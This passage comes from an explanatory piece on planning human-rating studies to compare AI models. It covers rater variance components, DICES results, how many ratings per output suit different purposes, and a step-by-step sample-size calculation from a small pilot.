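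Accounting for which rater gave each rating made significant results harder to get. In a dataset where groups of people each rated a batch of 20 social media comments, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. For average error, the number needed rose from 500 to 1,000, and the best number of ratings per comment rose from 9 to 20. In DICES, where everyone rated every conversation, the best number of ratings per conversation for average error rose from 40 to 100, the highest number tested.

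In DICES, the number of ratings per item is also the number of people in the study, so this isn't clearly an argument for more ratings per item. Going from 40 to 100 ratings per conversation means going from 40 people to 100, and the simulation couldn't test whether those 100 people would have been more useful if each had rated different conversations. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* recommends using more workers per item, but this has the same ambiguity because the same workers rate all the items in its simulations.

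Whether 1,000 ratings are enough also depends on the size of the difference between the models. In the 2026 simulations, the worse model was a copy of the better one with some of its responses changed at random. For DICES, 1,000 ratings were enough to detect a difference in average error when 30% of the responses had changed, but it took 2,500 when 20% had changed.

The translation study and Steen and Markert's work are much more relevant to comparing models by their average ratings than the studies of answer keys are. Both suggest collecting one rating per output. The translation study used experts and never had more than three ratings per item, so the result might differ for untrained raters. But the calculation for the invented study gives the same answer even with a large residual.

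More ratings per output are useful for other purposes:

| Purpose | Ratings per output |
|---|---|
| Finding out which model is better on average | One, with the work spread over many raters |
| Telling individual outputs apart | In the invented study, three for a reliability of 0.75 and nine for 0.90 |
| Measuring how far people disagree about an output | More than ten |

If half of all users would call a reply unsafe, the standard error of the estimated share is 16 percentage points with ten raters and 5 points with 100.

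### From a pilot to a sample size

The first step is to choose the smallest difference that would matter, such as 0.3 points. This choice should depend on how people will use the result, not on the gap between models in the pilot. With five prompts and five raters, that gap would have a standard error of nearly 0.6 points, so it could easily be far larger than the true difference or in the wrong direction.

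The second step is a pilot in which every rater scores every model's answers to the same prompts. Four models, five prompts and five raters make 100 ratings. Even if this pilot gave the same components as the invented study, the estimates would be very imprecise. The model×rater component would be estimated at 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.10, so its true value could plausibly be as high as 0.25. The sum of the model×prompt component and the residual would be estimated at 1.50, but its true value could plausibly be as high as 2.20.

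The third step is to choose a number of raters and calculate how many prompts they need. If each prompt goes to one rater, who scores all the models' answers, rearranging the formula for the smallest detectable difference gives:

prompts = (model×prompt + residual) / ((difference / 2.8)² / 2 − model×rater / raters)

With 100 raters and a difference of 0.3, this is 1.50/(0.00574 − 0.0005), or about 290 prompts. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of raters, using both the pilot's estimates and the cautious values of 0.25 and 2.20.

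| Raters | Prompts needed, pilot estimates | Prompts needed, cautious values |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 370 | No number is enough |
| 50 | 320 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 290 | 680 |
| 200 | 270 | 490 |

If the pilot's estimates are right, using 100 raters instead of 30 saves only 80 prompts. But if raters' preferences for particular models are stronger than the pilot suggested, 30 raters couldn't detect a difference of 0.3 points with any number of prompts. The main reason to add raters is that a small pilot can't measure the strength of these preferences well.

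Researchers who can't use 680 prompts could start with 290 and prepare more. After the first 100 or so, they can estimate the noise again and adjust the target, preferably without looking at which model is ahead. They shouldn't keep adding prompts until the difference becomes significant, because repeated testing makes a false positive more likely.

The final plan is worth checking by simulation, especially if many scores are at the top of the scale. In the method described in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, researchers generate thousands of artificial datasets with the planned numbers of prompts and raters, an assumed difference between the models, and realistic noise. They run the planned test on each dataset and count how often the difference is significant and in the right direction. The paper recommends trying a range of assumptions, since the true values are unknown.

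If the study is still too expensive, asking raters a better question may help. In the invented study, halving the residual from 0.90 to 0.45 would reduce the smallest detectable difference with 300 prompts and 300 raters from 0.28 to 0.24 points. Getting the same improvement from a larger sample would take about 120 more prompts, each with its own rater.
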